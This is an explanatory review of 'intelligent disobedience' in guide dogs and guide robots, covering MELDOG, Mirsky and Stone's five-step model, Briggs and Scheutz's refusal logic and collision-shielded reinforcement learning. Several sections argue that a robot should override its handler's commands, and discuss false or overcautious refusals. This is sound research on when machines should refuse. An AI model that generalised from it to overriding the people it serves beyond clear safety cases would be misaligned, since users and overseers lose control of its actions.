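Miller's example of a low branch is a harder case than a moving car because the branch threatens only the person. Israel Guide Dog Center's *Can the dog judge width and height?* explains that trainers teach dogs to judge their partner's width and, with more difficulty, height.

In the early 1930s, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and his colleague Emanuel Sarris developed a method for training guide dogs at a research institute in Hamburg. Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal perceives and acts in it, which he thought depended on the animal's body. A bar at the height of a man's waist hardly exists in the Umwelt of a dog that can walk under it. To make the bar matter to the dog, Uexküll and Sarris changed the dog's body by attaching a cart that imitated a human being, which became known as the "phantom man" (Magnus, 2014, *Training guide dogs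 of the blind with the "phantom man" method*).

The dog then walked around with the cart. A bar high enough to clear the dog's back would catch the cart, and a ditch the dog could hop across would stop it. This taught the dog which objects were obstacles for the pair. Some schools and trainers in Central Europe still used the method in 2014.

Magnus (2016), in *Semiotics in the interaction of guide dogs and visually impaired persons*, adds that the cart made the dog less dependent on the trainer's signals while it learned. In the same decade, The Seeing Eye instead used the instructor's body as a stand-in for the handler's. According to *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, apprentices there wore a blindfold 24 hours a day for their first month so that they would later walk, turn and react as a blind handler would. A dog can pick up hints from an instructor who knows the branch is there, but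 not from a cart.

The cart undermines Miller's argument from the branch. A dog can learn to avoid branches by treating itself as taller and wider than it is, much as a driver gets used to the width of a car. This takes more than a reflex, because the dog has to judge unfamiliar gaps, but it needs to represent only the size of itself and its handler together, not the handler's point of view. A school could test how flexible this ability is by giving a trained dog a short handler and then a tall one, and watching whether it chooses different gaps before anyone bumps their head.

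### Is a trained refusal disobedience?

On one view, a guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb is still obeying its training. It has learned to set off on "forward", but also never to step towards a moving car, whatever the handler says, and the second rule is stronger. "Disobedience" is then just a flattering name for good training. This view fits schools' training methods, since trainers reward the dog for staying put, and the experiments give little reason to suppose that the dog is doing anything more.

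In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) similarly warn against confusing true disobedience in robots with behaviour that merely fails to conform. They argue that an agent can disobey an instruction only if it has some understanding of it. For example, a wheelchair that doesn't move because its battery is flat isn't disobeying the user who pushes the joystick.

Whether a guide dog passes this test depends on how much understanding the test requires. If the dog must grasp what the handler wants and why, it may well fail. If it only has to connect the word with an action and then withhold that action, a trained dog passes, because it does set off on "forward" when the road is clear. It would also help to know whether the dog is refusing a specific command. If it freezes near every car, whatever its handler has just said, it is reacting to the cars. But if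 it won't go forward into the road and will still turn right along the pavement with the same car in view, it is refusing the command to go forward.

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) addresses a related objection, that a machine can't really disobey if its developers programmed it to. She traces the objection to a 2023 keynote by Scheutz and answers that the machine disobeys the user, not its developers. Its refusal of the user's command is real, however the developers produced it. The same reply works for dogs. A guide dog that refuses a command disobeys the handler who gave it, even though a trainer taught the dog when to refuse.

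Mirsky's reply seems right. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order because the regulations forbid it is also following a stronger rule, and we still say he disobeyed the officer. But the reply identifies only whom the agent disobeys. It doesn't show that the agent understands anything, and Mirsky doesn't claim it does. She cites Arnold and colleagues on the need to understand the instruction, and on her account, a machine that misreads a command only appears to rebel.

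Mirsky ranks disobedience on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control of the pair's path. The scale measures how much control the dog takes from the handler, so a dog could reach level 3 without knowing that its handler is blind.

On present evidence, it is therefore safer to read the "because" in the definition of intelligent disobedience as referring to the trainers' reason rather than the dog's. The trainers know that the handler can't see the car, and they train the dog in a habit that makes it act as if it knew this too.

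### What a machine would have to copy

An engineer can therefore copy the basic behaviour without giving the robot a model of the handler's mind. The robot has to detect hazards to a human body, including those above the robot's own height, and some recent guide robots model the handler's height. The robot also needs a rule that the handler can't override by repeating the command.

A robot built this way would share the dog's limits, refusing only in the kinds of situation its designers had thought of. Scheutz, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* (2016), argues that a robot should do more, reasoning through the possible consequences of an instruction and deciding whether they are acceptable. Mirsky would also have it look further ahead. Her example is a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, and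 proposes another way. A guide dog can't do this, because only the handler knows the route.

The robot would also ignore what the person knows. This does little harm at a kerb, but it matters for people who can see the hazard, such as some wheelchair users. Engineers can't learn how to solve this problem from guide dogs, because there is no good evidence that the dogs keep track of what their handlers know.

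## MELDOG, the first guide dog robot

Susumu Tachi proposed a robot guide dog in 1975. He and Kiyoshi Komoriya developed it at the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory, a Japanese government institute whose initials gave the robot its name. According to *Guide Dog Robot MELDOG*, Tachi and Komoriya's short history of their work, the government funded a six-year project from 1977, and the laboratory had built four prototypes, Mark I to Mark IV, by the time it ended.

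### Obedience, disobedience and communication

*Electrocutaneous Communication in a Guide Dog Robot (MELDOG)* (Tachi, Tanie and colleagues, 1985) describes how the designers divided a guide dog's work into three functions. Obedience meant leading the handler along the route. Intelligent disobedience meant detecting and avoiding obstacles in the handler's path. Communication between robot and handler had to avoid interfering with the handler's remaining senses, especially hearing. The team built navigation first because guide dog schools teach obedience before disobedience.

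This use of "intelligent disobedience" is broader than the usual one because it includes ordinary steering round obstacles. Tachi, Komoriya and colleagues' earlier paper on Mark II, *ランドマークとマップを用いる移動機械の誘導法* (1980; roughly "A method of guiding mobile machines using landmarks and maps"), defines the function more narrowly. When the robot meets an obstacle, it refuses the handler's command in the guide dog sense, by stopping, and tells the handler about the obstacle.

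### Finding the way

MELDOG navigated with a map loaded from a cassette tape. The map recorded only landmarks at crossings and the links between them, leaving out shops and houses. Each link included the code of the next landmark, the distance to it and the steering angle. The robot set its front wheel to that angle, drove that distance and began looking for the landmark.

At first the landmarks were white strips on the road, about 2 metres long and 15 centimetres wide. The robot used rows of light sensors at its front and back to detect a strip, and followed it until it was lined up again. This corrected any error from the last stretch of road before the robot started the next stretch.

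The handler could use the map in two ways. In the first, the robot stopped at each crossing and waited for the handler to choose left, right, straight on or stop with a switch connected to it by cable. This is close to how a handler directs a dog. In the second, the handler entered codes for the start and the destination, and the robot chose the route, which no guide dog does. It still stopped at crossings, but only to signal which way it was about to turn, and the handler's only command was to start again.

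The team simulated the route search on a map of a 500-by-500-metre area of western Tokyo with 276 landmarks. The slowest search took about six seconds. The program could score a route by its length, the number of landmarks on it and the number of turns, so a handler who found turns stressful could have a longer route with fewer turns.

The team then tested Mark II's steering outdoors, on an asphalt road in the laboratory's grounds. They stuck nine strips of white cloth tape to the road, 9 metres apart in the shape of a T. The surface was considerably worse than an ordinary road, but the robot could travel from any end of the T to any other. The team gave no figures for a person following the robot, and the course had no obstacles at which it might have refused to proceed.

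A calculation in the same paper suggested that the strips could be much further apart. In the worst case, the robot would leave a strip pointing 0.01 radians off course and drift sideways one centimetre for every metre it travelled. It could still detect the next strip when 27.5 centimetres off course, so the strips could be 27.5 metres apart. The average gap on the Tokyo map was 24 metres, so one landmark at each crossing looked like enough. But the calculation assumed a perfect road, and two years later Tachi, Komoriya and colleagues (1982) wrote in *Course Control of an Autonomous Travel Robot with a Direction-Controlled Visual Sensor* that the robot had needed a landmark every ten metres.

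Painting a strip every ten metres would have confined the robot to a few prepared streets. In simulation and preliminary experiments, the team tried finding the edge of the street with a camera on a turntable, which had a movable mirror for viewing near or far. They also replaced the strips with poles and flat walls, which the robot located by ultrasound. Komoriya, Tachi and Tanie, in *移動ロボットの自律誘導の一方法* (1984), tested the ultrasonic method on a three-wheeled, 69-kilogram prototype that was 94 centimetres long and had a sensor range of about 3 metres. As it drove past an object about a metre to its left, it could work out its position to within 2 centimetres if its heading was already known. Komoriya and colleagues' English summary, *A Method for Autonomous Locomotion of Mobile Robots*, illustrates this work with Mark III and Mark IV.

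### Keeping pace and signalling through the skin

MELDOG's designers describe a cable for commands and signals, but no stiff handle like the one on a guide dog's harness. The robot therefore needed another way to detect where the handler was, and the handler needed another way to tell what the robot was doing.

The handler wore an ultrasonic transmitter on their belt, and two receivers on the robot picked up its signal. The robot triangulated the handler's position from the two readings and adjusted its speed to stay about a metre ahead.

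The designers called an area behind the robot the safety zone. As long as the handler walked inside it, facing the right way, they felt no signal from the robot. Tachi and colleagues wanted the handler to be free to concentrate on their own senses and decisions, and the robot to interrupt only when something was wrong.

A handler who strayed felt mild electrical pulses on the upper arm. On Mark I, 100 pulses a second meant that the handler was outside the zone, and ten a second meant that they were facing the wrong way. The code was not entirely intuitive, because fast pulses on the right arm meant "step right" but slow pulses on the same arm meant "turn left".

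The pulses also had to feel equally strong throughout a walk, although sweat and pressure change the skin's electrical resistance. In the laboratory, people compared pulses of different currents and lengths, and the team looked for pairs that felt the same. For pulses shorter than a thousandth of a second, two felt equally strong when

I₁² × T₁ = I₂² × T₂

where I is the current and T the length of the pulse. A pulse of 4.7 milliamps lasting 100 microseconds should therefore feel like one of 2.35 milliamps lasting 400. With the resistance constant, this quantity is proportional to the pulse's energy. The team built a circuit that measured the energy as it delivered each pulse and cut the pulse off at the right amount.

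By varying both strength and rate, the team could convey about 3 bits of information per signal, enough to distinguish some six to nine signals. Mark I used only four, two on each arm. Another signal could have meant "obstacle ahead", but neither the 1980 nor the 1985 paper specifies one, and the later paper lists the choice of display for navigation information as a remaining problem. The team planned to add speech, partly so that the robot could address pedestrians and drivers. Later robots also speak to the handler, as in *From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues, 2026).

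### When a command met an obstacle

When the handler has stopped at a landmark and presses the switch for straight on, MELDOG looks up the next landmark and sets off, with the handler a metre behind. If its sensors then detect something in the way, it stops obeying the command and warns the handler, according to Tachi and colleagues' 1985 paper. Its next action depends on how the object is moving.

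| What the robot detects | What it does | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Something coming towards the handler | Stops, and alerts both the handler and the moving object | The handler or the other party |
| Something ahead going the same way, but slower | Signals the handler to slow down and follow | The handler |
| Something crossing in front | Waits until it has passed | The robot |
| A stationary obstacle with room to pass | Leads the handler round it to the next landmark | The robot |
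| A stationary obstacle with no room to pass | Looks for another route to the destination | The robot |

Under the 1980 specification, the robot was to stop and warn the handler when it met an obstacle that the pair could not pass. The handler would then use a cane, their remaining senses and the robot's sensors to work out what was there, and decide what to do. The 1982 paper also describes obstacle detection as a task shared by the handler and the robot. By 1985, the robot was to look for a gap by itself, and for a new route if there was none.

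The 1980 design resembles Guide Dogs for the Blind's rule for a total barricade, and the 1985 design resembles the detours that the Israel Guide Dog Center praises. A detour may make the handler lose track of the route, but this matters less in MELDOG's automatic mode because the robot has the map. When the handler chooses the turns, the robot has no destination and can't plan a new route, so the 1980 design makes more sense in that mode.

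It is hard to know how well MELDOG's responses to obstacles worked. In 1980 the team had already built the pace-keeping and was reporting on the navigation, but the responses to obstacles were still a specification. The 1985 paper describes them as things the robot does and concludes that the prototypes showed the method was feasible. It does not report how many obstacles the robot met, how many it missed or how often it stopped unnecessarily. The figures in these papers are for steering, route-finding, locating landmarks and feeling pulses on the skin, so they don't show whether MELDOG could disobey reliably.

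### How much of the dog it reproduced

In *Dog Beats Robot in Consumer Tests*, Kuusisto (2013) recalls telling an engineer that a guide dog stops at kerbs and stairs and allows for the pair's combined width. The engineer was confident until Kuusisto came to the last task, intelligent disobedience.

Of the items on this list, MELDOG's design accounts for the combined width of robot and handler, since the robot looks for a space that the handler can pass through safely. It stops at crossings because of a landmark in its map, not because it detects a kerb. Nothing in the design deals with stairs, which a 69-kilogram machine on three wheels could hardly have climbed. As part of the same work, the laboratory did some basic research on a legged walking robot.

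Mirsky and Stone's *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021) proposes a robot that could replace a guide dog. It credits Tachi and Komoriya with the first robotic guide dog for collision avoidance and with a specific implementation of intelligent disobedience "in the context of obstacle avoidance". That seems about right, since the robot was meant to put a detected hazard ahead of the handler's command, which is essentially what a guide dog does at the kerb. It could do so only for hazards that its sensors could detect and its designers had listed.

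Traffic is the most important gap. The design includes waiting for something crossing in front, but a guide dog refuses before the car gets there. An ultrasonic sensor like the one MELDOG used for poles and walls would have detected cars at about 3 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers in 0.36 seconds. In the earlier example, the dog refused while the turning car was still 20 metres away.

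When something came towards the handler, MELDOG stopped and raised the alarm. If a collision still threatened, the 1980 specification called for the robot to warn the other party, which would leave a driver responsible for avoiding the handler. Stopping may not be enough to avoid a car, and a guide dog can also back up or speed up to get its handler out of the way.

Neither paper describes a way to detect a branch at head height or a sudden drop, such as a platform edge or a hole in the pavement. The prototype that Komoriya and colleagues tested was 62.5 centimetres tall, so it could have driven under a branch that would hit the handler in the face, and it had nothing like Uexküll and Sarris's cart to catch on the branch.

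MELDOG also could do little to hold its handler back. Mirsky and Stone complain that earlier guiding devices, which they call "passive", could advise their users but not physically enforce a decision. The word doesn't quite fit MELDOG, which drove itself and led the way. But a handler who missed its warning would have kept walking, and at a normal pace would have reached the stationary robot in less than a second. The robot might have stopped them when they walked into it. If they were drifting sideways towards a platform edge, like the man who died in Tokyo, it could only have sent pulses to their arm.

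A guide dog has to keep refusing when the handler insists with "hop up", but neither paper explains what MELDOG would do if the handler pressed "straight on" a second time. In the 1980 version, the handler chose the next move, which suggests that the robot would obey. This is reasonable if the obstacle is a parked bicycle, which the handler can find with a cane, but not if it is a car.

The robot also could not detect when a safe command was a mistake. When the handler chose each turn, the robot had no information about the destination, so it could not tell a wrong turn from a change of plan. If it was given the destination, it chose the turns itself, so the only command it could disobey was the one to start.

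## The seeing-eye robot challenge and its five steps

MELDOG's designers began with hazards that a robot's sensors could detect, whereas Mirsky and Stone started from the command in 2021. They asked whether anyone could build a service robot that replaces or surpasses a guide dog, and proposed this as a "grand challenge", a long-term problem for researchers to share. They had not built such a robot. Part of their case is that guide dogs are scarce. Only about 2 percent of blind people have one, and each dog costs more than $50,000, takes up to two years to breed, raise, train and place, and then works for less than ten years.

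Mirsky and Stone treat decision-making as the core of the problem, and write that the challenge concerns the robot's "brains, not its eyes, ears, or body". Researchers still have to solve problems with sensing, walking and battery life, but Mirsky and Stone think they can work on these separately.

Robots have since become much better at seeing and walking. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports on Xiaosu, a four-legged robot that leads blind people around the Chinese city of Suzhou and announces obstacles and red lights. People there can book one of several dozen such robots through an app.

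Deciding isn't entirely separate from seeing, though. Suppose a car is 25 metres from a crossing and the robot estimates its speed at 5 metres per second. The car should arrive in five seconds, and a handler walking at 1.3 metres per second needs only 2.7 seconds to clear a 3.5-metre lane. If the car is really doing 10 metres per second, it arrives in 2.5 seconds, while the handler is still in the lane. The robot reasoned correctly from a wrong measurement. When the measurement is right and the car is close, the decision is easy, but it gets harder when the robot also has to work out what the handler is trying to do.

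### The five steps

Mirsky and Stone take their starting point from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to obey people except where obeying would let a human come to harm. Existing machines mostly handle the exception with fixed limits on what they can do. Mirsky and Stone want a robot that can reason about cases where the right action is the opposite of the instruction, and they divide this reasoning into five steps. They describe the steps in words, which translate roughly into these inputs and outputs:

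| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standing objectives (their "global objectives") | The designers' aims, the surroundings and the robot's abilities | Goals that always hold, such as keeping the handler safe |
| Present goal (their "local objectives") | The handler's commands and other communication | What the handler wants now, usually to reach a place |
| Plan recognition | The present goal, the surroundings and the handler's actions so far | How the handler means to get there |
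| Consistency check | The plan and both sets of objectives | A conflict, or none |
| Mediation | The conflict and any other ways to reach the goal | A decision to wait, propose another route or override |

Identifying the handler's present goal raises the value alignment problem, because what people say may be an imperfect guide to what they want. Plan recognition requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else knows and intends. Several plans can fit the same behaviour, so the robot may have to interact with the handler to find out which is right. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) also applies these steps to a care-home robot.

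### A car, a "hop up" and a second crossing

In Mirsky and Stone's example, a handler wants to cross a road and doesn't know that a car is approaching. The robot stays at the kerb, and the handler says "hop up". There may be another crossing nearby. To fill in the details, suppose the handler is going to a pharmacy directly opposite, the car will be gone in six seconds, and the other crossing is 40 metres to the right.

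The robot's standing objective, which it had before the walk began, is to keep the handler safe. The present goal is the pharmacy, which the handler may have named when they set out. Both crossings lead there, so the robot has to recognise which one the handler has in mind. A handler who faces the road and says "hop up" probably means to cross here. In the consistency check, the robot compares that plan with its standing objective and finds that stepping out now would put the handler in front of the car.

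In mediation, the robot can stand still until the road is clear or lead the handler to the second crossing. Here it should wait, because the road will be clear in six seconds and the detour would take about a minute. At 1.3 metres per second, the second crossing is about 31 seconds away, and the handler would have to walk the same distance back on the far side. If roadworks had closed the first crossing, the detour would be the better choice.

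### Where each step can fail

A mistake in the standing objectives would affect every walk. If the designers had thought of cars but not bicycles, the robot could lead the handler into a cyclist's path without warning. If they had set it to refuse to cross whenever a vehicle was in view, the handler would be stuck at the kerb of a busy street even when there were safe gaps in the traffic. Mirsky and Stone also allow standing objectives that go beyond the handler's immediate interests, such as saving battery power or collecting data. The robot might then avoid a longer route without the handler knowing why.

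A robot that mistook the handler's current goal would give the wrong help. For example, if it assumed that a handler on the way to the pharmacy was going to work, it might propose a crossing that led away from the pharmacy.

The robot can also misread the handler's plan even when it has recognised the right goal. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches that a handler can use a gentle "hopp-up" to ask the dog to bring them closer to a kerb just out of reach. A robot that mistook this for an order to cross would refuse a harmless half-step, leaving the handler to feel for the kerb with one foot. Mistaking a dangerous movement for part of a safe plan would be worse. In Mirsky and Stone's description, the robot checks the plan it has recognised. If it wrongly inferred that the handler meant to follow the pavement to the second crossing, it could approve that plan while the handler was stepping into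 the road. The robot therefore also needs to check the pair's next movement, whatever plan it has inferred.

If the consistency check misses a car, the robot sets off as it does at a safe crossing, so the handler gets no sign that anything is wrong. If the check detects a car that isn't there, the result is a false refusal, which the handler can't tell from a justified one unless the robot gives a reason.

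In mediation, a robot that is right about the car can still hurt the handler. It could brake so hard that someone with poor balance falls. Mirsky and Stone point out that diabetes, the leading cause of blindness in American adults, often comes with other health problems that affect mobility. The robot could also turn towards the second crossing without telling the handler, who would then no longer know which way they were facing.

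In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) acknowledge that the five steps barely cover how to carry out the disobedience and deal with what follows. They compare their model with Alexandra Coman and David Aha's account of "rebel agents" (AI systems that may refuse goals or plans), which has a separate stage for each. They add that a guide that changes the route should do so in a way the handler can understand and accept.

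### Why a hard safety limit does not count

Mirsky and Stone regard reasoning about the user's goal as essential to intelligent disobedience. A smart wheelchair that keeps its user from hitting a wall doesn't qualify, because it stops no matter where the user is trying to go. In their companion paper, they describe a wheelchair that would qualify. It brakes or slows down on a congested road even though there is no immediate danger and the user keeps pressing to go faster.

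This test is too strict for guide dogs, which inspired it. A guide dog knows the destination only if it remembers a route the pair have often walked, according to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How does a dog know where a blind person wants to go*. If intelligent disobedience required reasoning about the goal, a dog's refusal at the kerb would usually not qualify. Mirsky's later examples are looser. In 2025 she included a robot vacuum cleaner that refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path, which requires no insight into what the user wants.

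A machine can therefore refuse a command without identifying the user's goal, but identifying it may help the machine refuse less often. For example, a wheelchair with a fixed limit will also stop a user who wants to nudge a door open with the footrest. If the wheelchair could recognise what the user was doing, it could allow slow contact with the door.

### The last word

Mirsky and Stone want the guide to make the final decision in specific hazardous situations. The reason is clearest with the command "hop up", which handlers are most likely to give when they can't tell why the dog has stalled. If the robot could only advise, the handler would have to decide without being able to see a hazard such as a car.

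The robot may have to physically stop a handler who is already walking, which takes what Mirsky and Stone call a reasonable amount of force. They suggest using impedance control, which regulates a robot's position and the force it applies together, and adapting it to the individual handler. A handler drifting off the left edge of the pavement needs a different response from one who is about to walk into a passing car. Mirsky and Stone accept that overriding a handler may conflict with respecting the handler's autonomy, and they hold designers accountable for what happens when a robot does so.

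Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that people should be able to overrule at least some of a machine's refusals. Guide robots are an awkward case for this view. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light while a driver is running the red, and they conclude that the person should have no choice. But they also argue that someone who gives a command should be able to override a refusal made for their own safety, if they have the authority and accept liability. The first conclusion is better for the kerb, because by the time a handler had understood the danger and accepted liability for ignoring it, the car would probably have passed.

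### How to evaluate the steps

Mirsky and Stone propose a way to assess most of the steps. For the standing objectives, they suggest accuracy, precision and efficiency, which are common measures in machine learning. The present goal needs similar measures along with the handler's impressions, including those of the robot's abilities. For plan recognition, they suggest no measure, but they identify recognising plans in unfamiliar places and choosing between rival explanations as abilities that matter.

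The measures for the consistency check are how efficiently and promptly the robot catches conflicts and what percentage of them it resolves without disobeying. Mediation is the last step, so its evaluation can also cover the whole process by measuring how well the robot achieves "safe, efficient, and explainable disobedience".

They set no target for any of these. A high percentage of conflicts resolved without disobedience is not always good, because a robot should not take time to discuss a command when a car is two seconds away. The percentage would be more useful alongside counts of missed hazards and false refusals, which are also missing for guide dogs.

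*When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a simulated environment for testing when and how robots refuse unsafe commands. It compares training methods by their effects on safety, trust and task performance. One method, which balances reward against a limit on unsafe behaviour, made the robots cautious and less efficient. Blocking unsafe actions outright also prevented unsafe compliance, and damaged trust less. These results come from simulation, so they may not apply to a real handler at a kerb.

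### The robot at the edge of the table

Researchers had already built robots that could refuse a command and explain why. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that a robot should check before accepting a directive:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do the task right now?
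4. Social role and obligation: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to comply?
5. Normative permissibility: would complying violate a principle?

They programmed the last two conditions as a rule in formal logic. In simplified notation, for a robot and a task X:

obliged(robot, X) and not permitted(robot, not X) ⇒ goal(robot, X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it is obliged to do X and has no permission to leave X undone. If X might harm anyone, including the robot, another rule permits the robot to leave X undone. The program can then no longer derive the goal, so the robot refuses.

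Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sat down and stood up when told to. Then, when it was near the edge of a table, a person told it to walk forward. The program accepted the goal and started the walking routine, which used sonar to check the way ahead. The sonar detected no surface, so the routine failed, and the robot said it couldn't walk forward because there was no support ahead.

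The program had now stored that fact. When the person repeated the command, the program rejected the goal before starting the routine, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch the robot. It said "Okay" and walked forward at the next command.

Repeating the command had no effect, but the promise changed the robot's answer. The program predicts harm at an edge only if it has no exception on record. The promise presumably supplied one, although Briggs and Scheutz do not explain that step. In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman describes a similar demonstration with a wall that the person knew was not solid. He explains that when a robot gives its reason, the person can supply whatever was missing.

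A refusal should end this way, provided the information is true and relevant to the danger. The program accepted the promise without checking it. Scheutz later gave the example of a child who pretends to play catch with a robot, then ducks so that the ball flies out of an open window. He concluded that robots must also consider the intentions of the people instructing them.

Information can also justify a risk without reducing it. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) rewrites an Asimov story in which engineers send a robot to collect selenium. In this version, the robot reports that caustic vapours will probably damage it. An engineer replies that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes.

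The same paper describes an experiment in which a robot protested when people told it to knock down a red tower of drink cans, but complied after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. A guide robot programmed to comply after repeated requests would take a persistent handler into the road.

The table also differs from the kerb because the danger was to the robot, and the person could see the edge and catch the robot. A blind handler who says that the road is clear usually knows less about the approaching car than the robot does, so the robot should keep refusing to cross. But if the robot has stopped at a curtain of plastic strips in a shop doorway, the handler may know that people walk straight through, and the robot should be able to use that information. A handler cannot explain the curtain to a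 dog and can only encourage it to go on.

### Does the guide need to know the plan?

A guide dog can work without knowing the handler's goal. In Mirsky and Stone's terms, the dog handles the standing objective and the consistency check, while the handler supplies the goal and the plan and does much of the mediation. For example, when a barricade blocks the whole path, Guide Dogs for the Blind lets the handler choose which way to turn. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) likewise finds that the guide in its model can prevent harm without knowing the goal.

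The handler's share of this work is harder if they don't know why the guide stopped. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving a guide dog team a camera and software that identifies the reason and says it aloud. The handler could then choose what to do without first searching for a wall or a stair. This would work without giving the dog or the software a destination.

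Mirsky's best example of why the robot should know the plan is the one described earlier, in which the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage. A robot that checked only the next few metres would take the turn and refuse at the crossing. The handler would be safe, but would have walked there for nothing. A robot that knew the route could suggest another one before the turn.

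So Mirsky and Stone's premise holds for a robot meant to surpass a guide dog, but not for one that only has to match the dog's refusal at the kerb. The latter needs a standing objective, reliable hazard detection and a way to hold its position when the handler insists. If its refusal also depended on guessing the handler's intentions, a wrong guess could make it fail.

The robot may not have to guess where the handler wants to go, because it can ask. When a user says "I'm thirsty", the robot built by Hayamizu and colleagues can offer the kitchen, three minutes away through one door, or a water fountain, one minute away with no doors. The user chooses, and the robot then has both the goal and the route. But Hayamizu and colleagues left disobedience out of their system, and in their trial with blind participants an expert operator controlled the robot's movements for safety. The trial therefore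 could not show whether having the route makes a robot better at refusing commands.

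## Guide robots that filter out unsafe movements

A guide robot can avoid many collisions by checking each small movement before making it, which doesn't require knowing where the handler is going. Its software predicts where the movement would put the robot and the handler, and cancels it if either would hit something. This method applies one test to every movement, unlike MELDOG, whose designers wrote a separate response for each kind of obstacle.

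*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (Hwang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-legged robot called Summer with a simple filter of this kind. Its software monitored two boxes on a map of the floor, one in front of the robot and one on the handler's side. The robot stopped if there was an obstacle in the front box, and stepped away from an obstacle in the side box to leave room for the handler. The handler's direction buttons only made the planner more likely to choose paths in that direction, so pressing one could not by itself send the pair into a wall.

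Unlike Summer's boxes, a person holding a handle moves relative to the robot. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a robot that predicts the person's movements as well as its own. The robot is AlienGo, a commercial four-legged model, fitted with a rigid harness.

### A reward for covering ground

The handler directs this robot with four spoken commands: forward, left, right and stop. The robot learned to carry them out in simulated buildings through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for each step was

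r = (d₂ − d₁) − a × (E₂ − E₁) − c − λ

Here d₁ and d₂ are the person's distances from the starting point before and after the step. E is how far beyond a permitted margin the person is facing away from the commanded direction, and a is its weight. The last two terms penalize collisions (c) and time (λ). Kim and colleagues measured distance and direction for the person rather than the robot, so that the robot would learn to give the person a smooth walk.

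Because the robot is rewarded for distance, it learns to correct the handler's mistakes. A handler in a corridor may say "forward" while facing slightly towards the wall. Walking straight ahead would soon end in a collision, but following the corridor keeps adding distance, so the robot learns to do that. A handler may also say "left" a few metres before the opening. Turning at once would gain nothing, so the robot carries on and turns where it can. If the command comes late, the robot can turn more than 90 degrees to get back to the opening.

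In these cases the robot departs from the literal command to do what the handler probably meant. The same reward could mislead it when the handler meant exactly what they said. For example, a handler might say "left" to face a closed office door. Because the robot can't gain any distance in that direction, it might treat the command as given too early and keep walking.

### Where the person will be

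The simplest model of a rigid harness keeps the person at a fixed distance from the robot, facing the same way. Under this model, the person moves the instant the robot does. Real people follow a moment later, and Kim and colleagues' "Delayed Harness" model allows for this. In one dimension, its update rule is

new gap = α × (gap just after the robot moves) + (1 − α) × (usual gap)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α means that the person takes longer to catch up.

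Suppose the person is at their usual distance of 0.6 metres behind the robot, and α is 0.4. The robot steps forward 0.25 metres, which stretches the gap to 0.85 metres. After the person follows, the gap is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.70 metres, so the person has moved forward 0.15 metres.

If the robot takes another step of the same length, the person advances 0.21 metres, nearly matching its pace. If the robot stops instead, the person still moves forward 0.06 metres. A robot that assumed its handler would stop at the same time would therefore underestimate how much room the handler needs. The full model applies the same rule to sideways position and to the direction the person is facing, so it also predicts how someone swings around behind a turning robot.

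To fit the model, Kim and colleagues recorded three blind or visually impaired people and six sighted people as they followed the robot along short scripted paths. When they fitted each model to each person separately, the Delayed Harness model's prediction error was 16 percent lower than the fixed harness model's. But a single Delayed Harness model fitted to everyone was less accurate than a fixed harness model fitted to the individual. People stand in different places and respond at different speeds, so such a robot would need to practise with its handler before they went out, much as a guide dog does.

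### Removing dangerous steps

The robot uses this prediction for action shielding, which suppresses any movement likely to cause a collision. It chooses among ten actions, including stopping, stepping forward, turning 10 degrees and stepping sideways or diagonally. For each action, the software draws circles around the robot and the person at their present and predicted next positions, then finds the smallest convex shape that contains all four circles. This shape must be free of obstacles because the harness fills the space between the robot and the person, and both move through the space between their old and new positions.

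The robot checks the shape with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the lidar detects something closer than the edge of the shape in any direction, the action counts as unsafe. The software multiplies the probability of choosing that action by a suppression factor and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one.

For example, suppose the robot would step forward with probability 0.6, step left with probability 0.3 and stop with probability 0.1, and the shield finds the forward step unsafe. A suppression factor of 0 rules out the forward step and raises the probabilities to 0.75 for stepping left and 0.25 for stopping. With a factor of 0.5, the robot would still step forward with probability of about 0.43. That would be reckless with a person holding the harness, but it is useful in simulation, where the robot has to make some mistakes to learn.

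The published procedure has no rule for cases where every action is unsafe, which can happen when an obstacle is already inside the zone. A factor of 0 would then make every probability zero, and the software could not rescale them. A working robot would need a fallback, presumably to stop and warn the handler.

### What the shield achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the shield in simulation, first with ideal sensors and then with noise added to the lidar and the depth camera. These are the main results:

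| Sensors | Shielding in training | Shielding in the test | Episodes without a collision | Average collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | None | 32% | 8.20 |
| Ideal | None | Full | 92% | 1.40 |
| Ideal | Strong (factor 0.1) | Full | 96% | 0.04 |
| Noisy | None | None | 52% | 3.96 |
| Noisy | None | Full | 72% | 3.16 |
| Noisy | Mild (factor 0.5) | Full | 84% | 1.48 |

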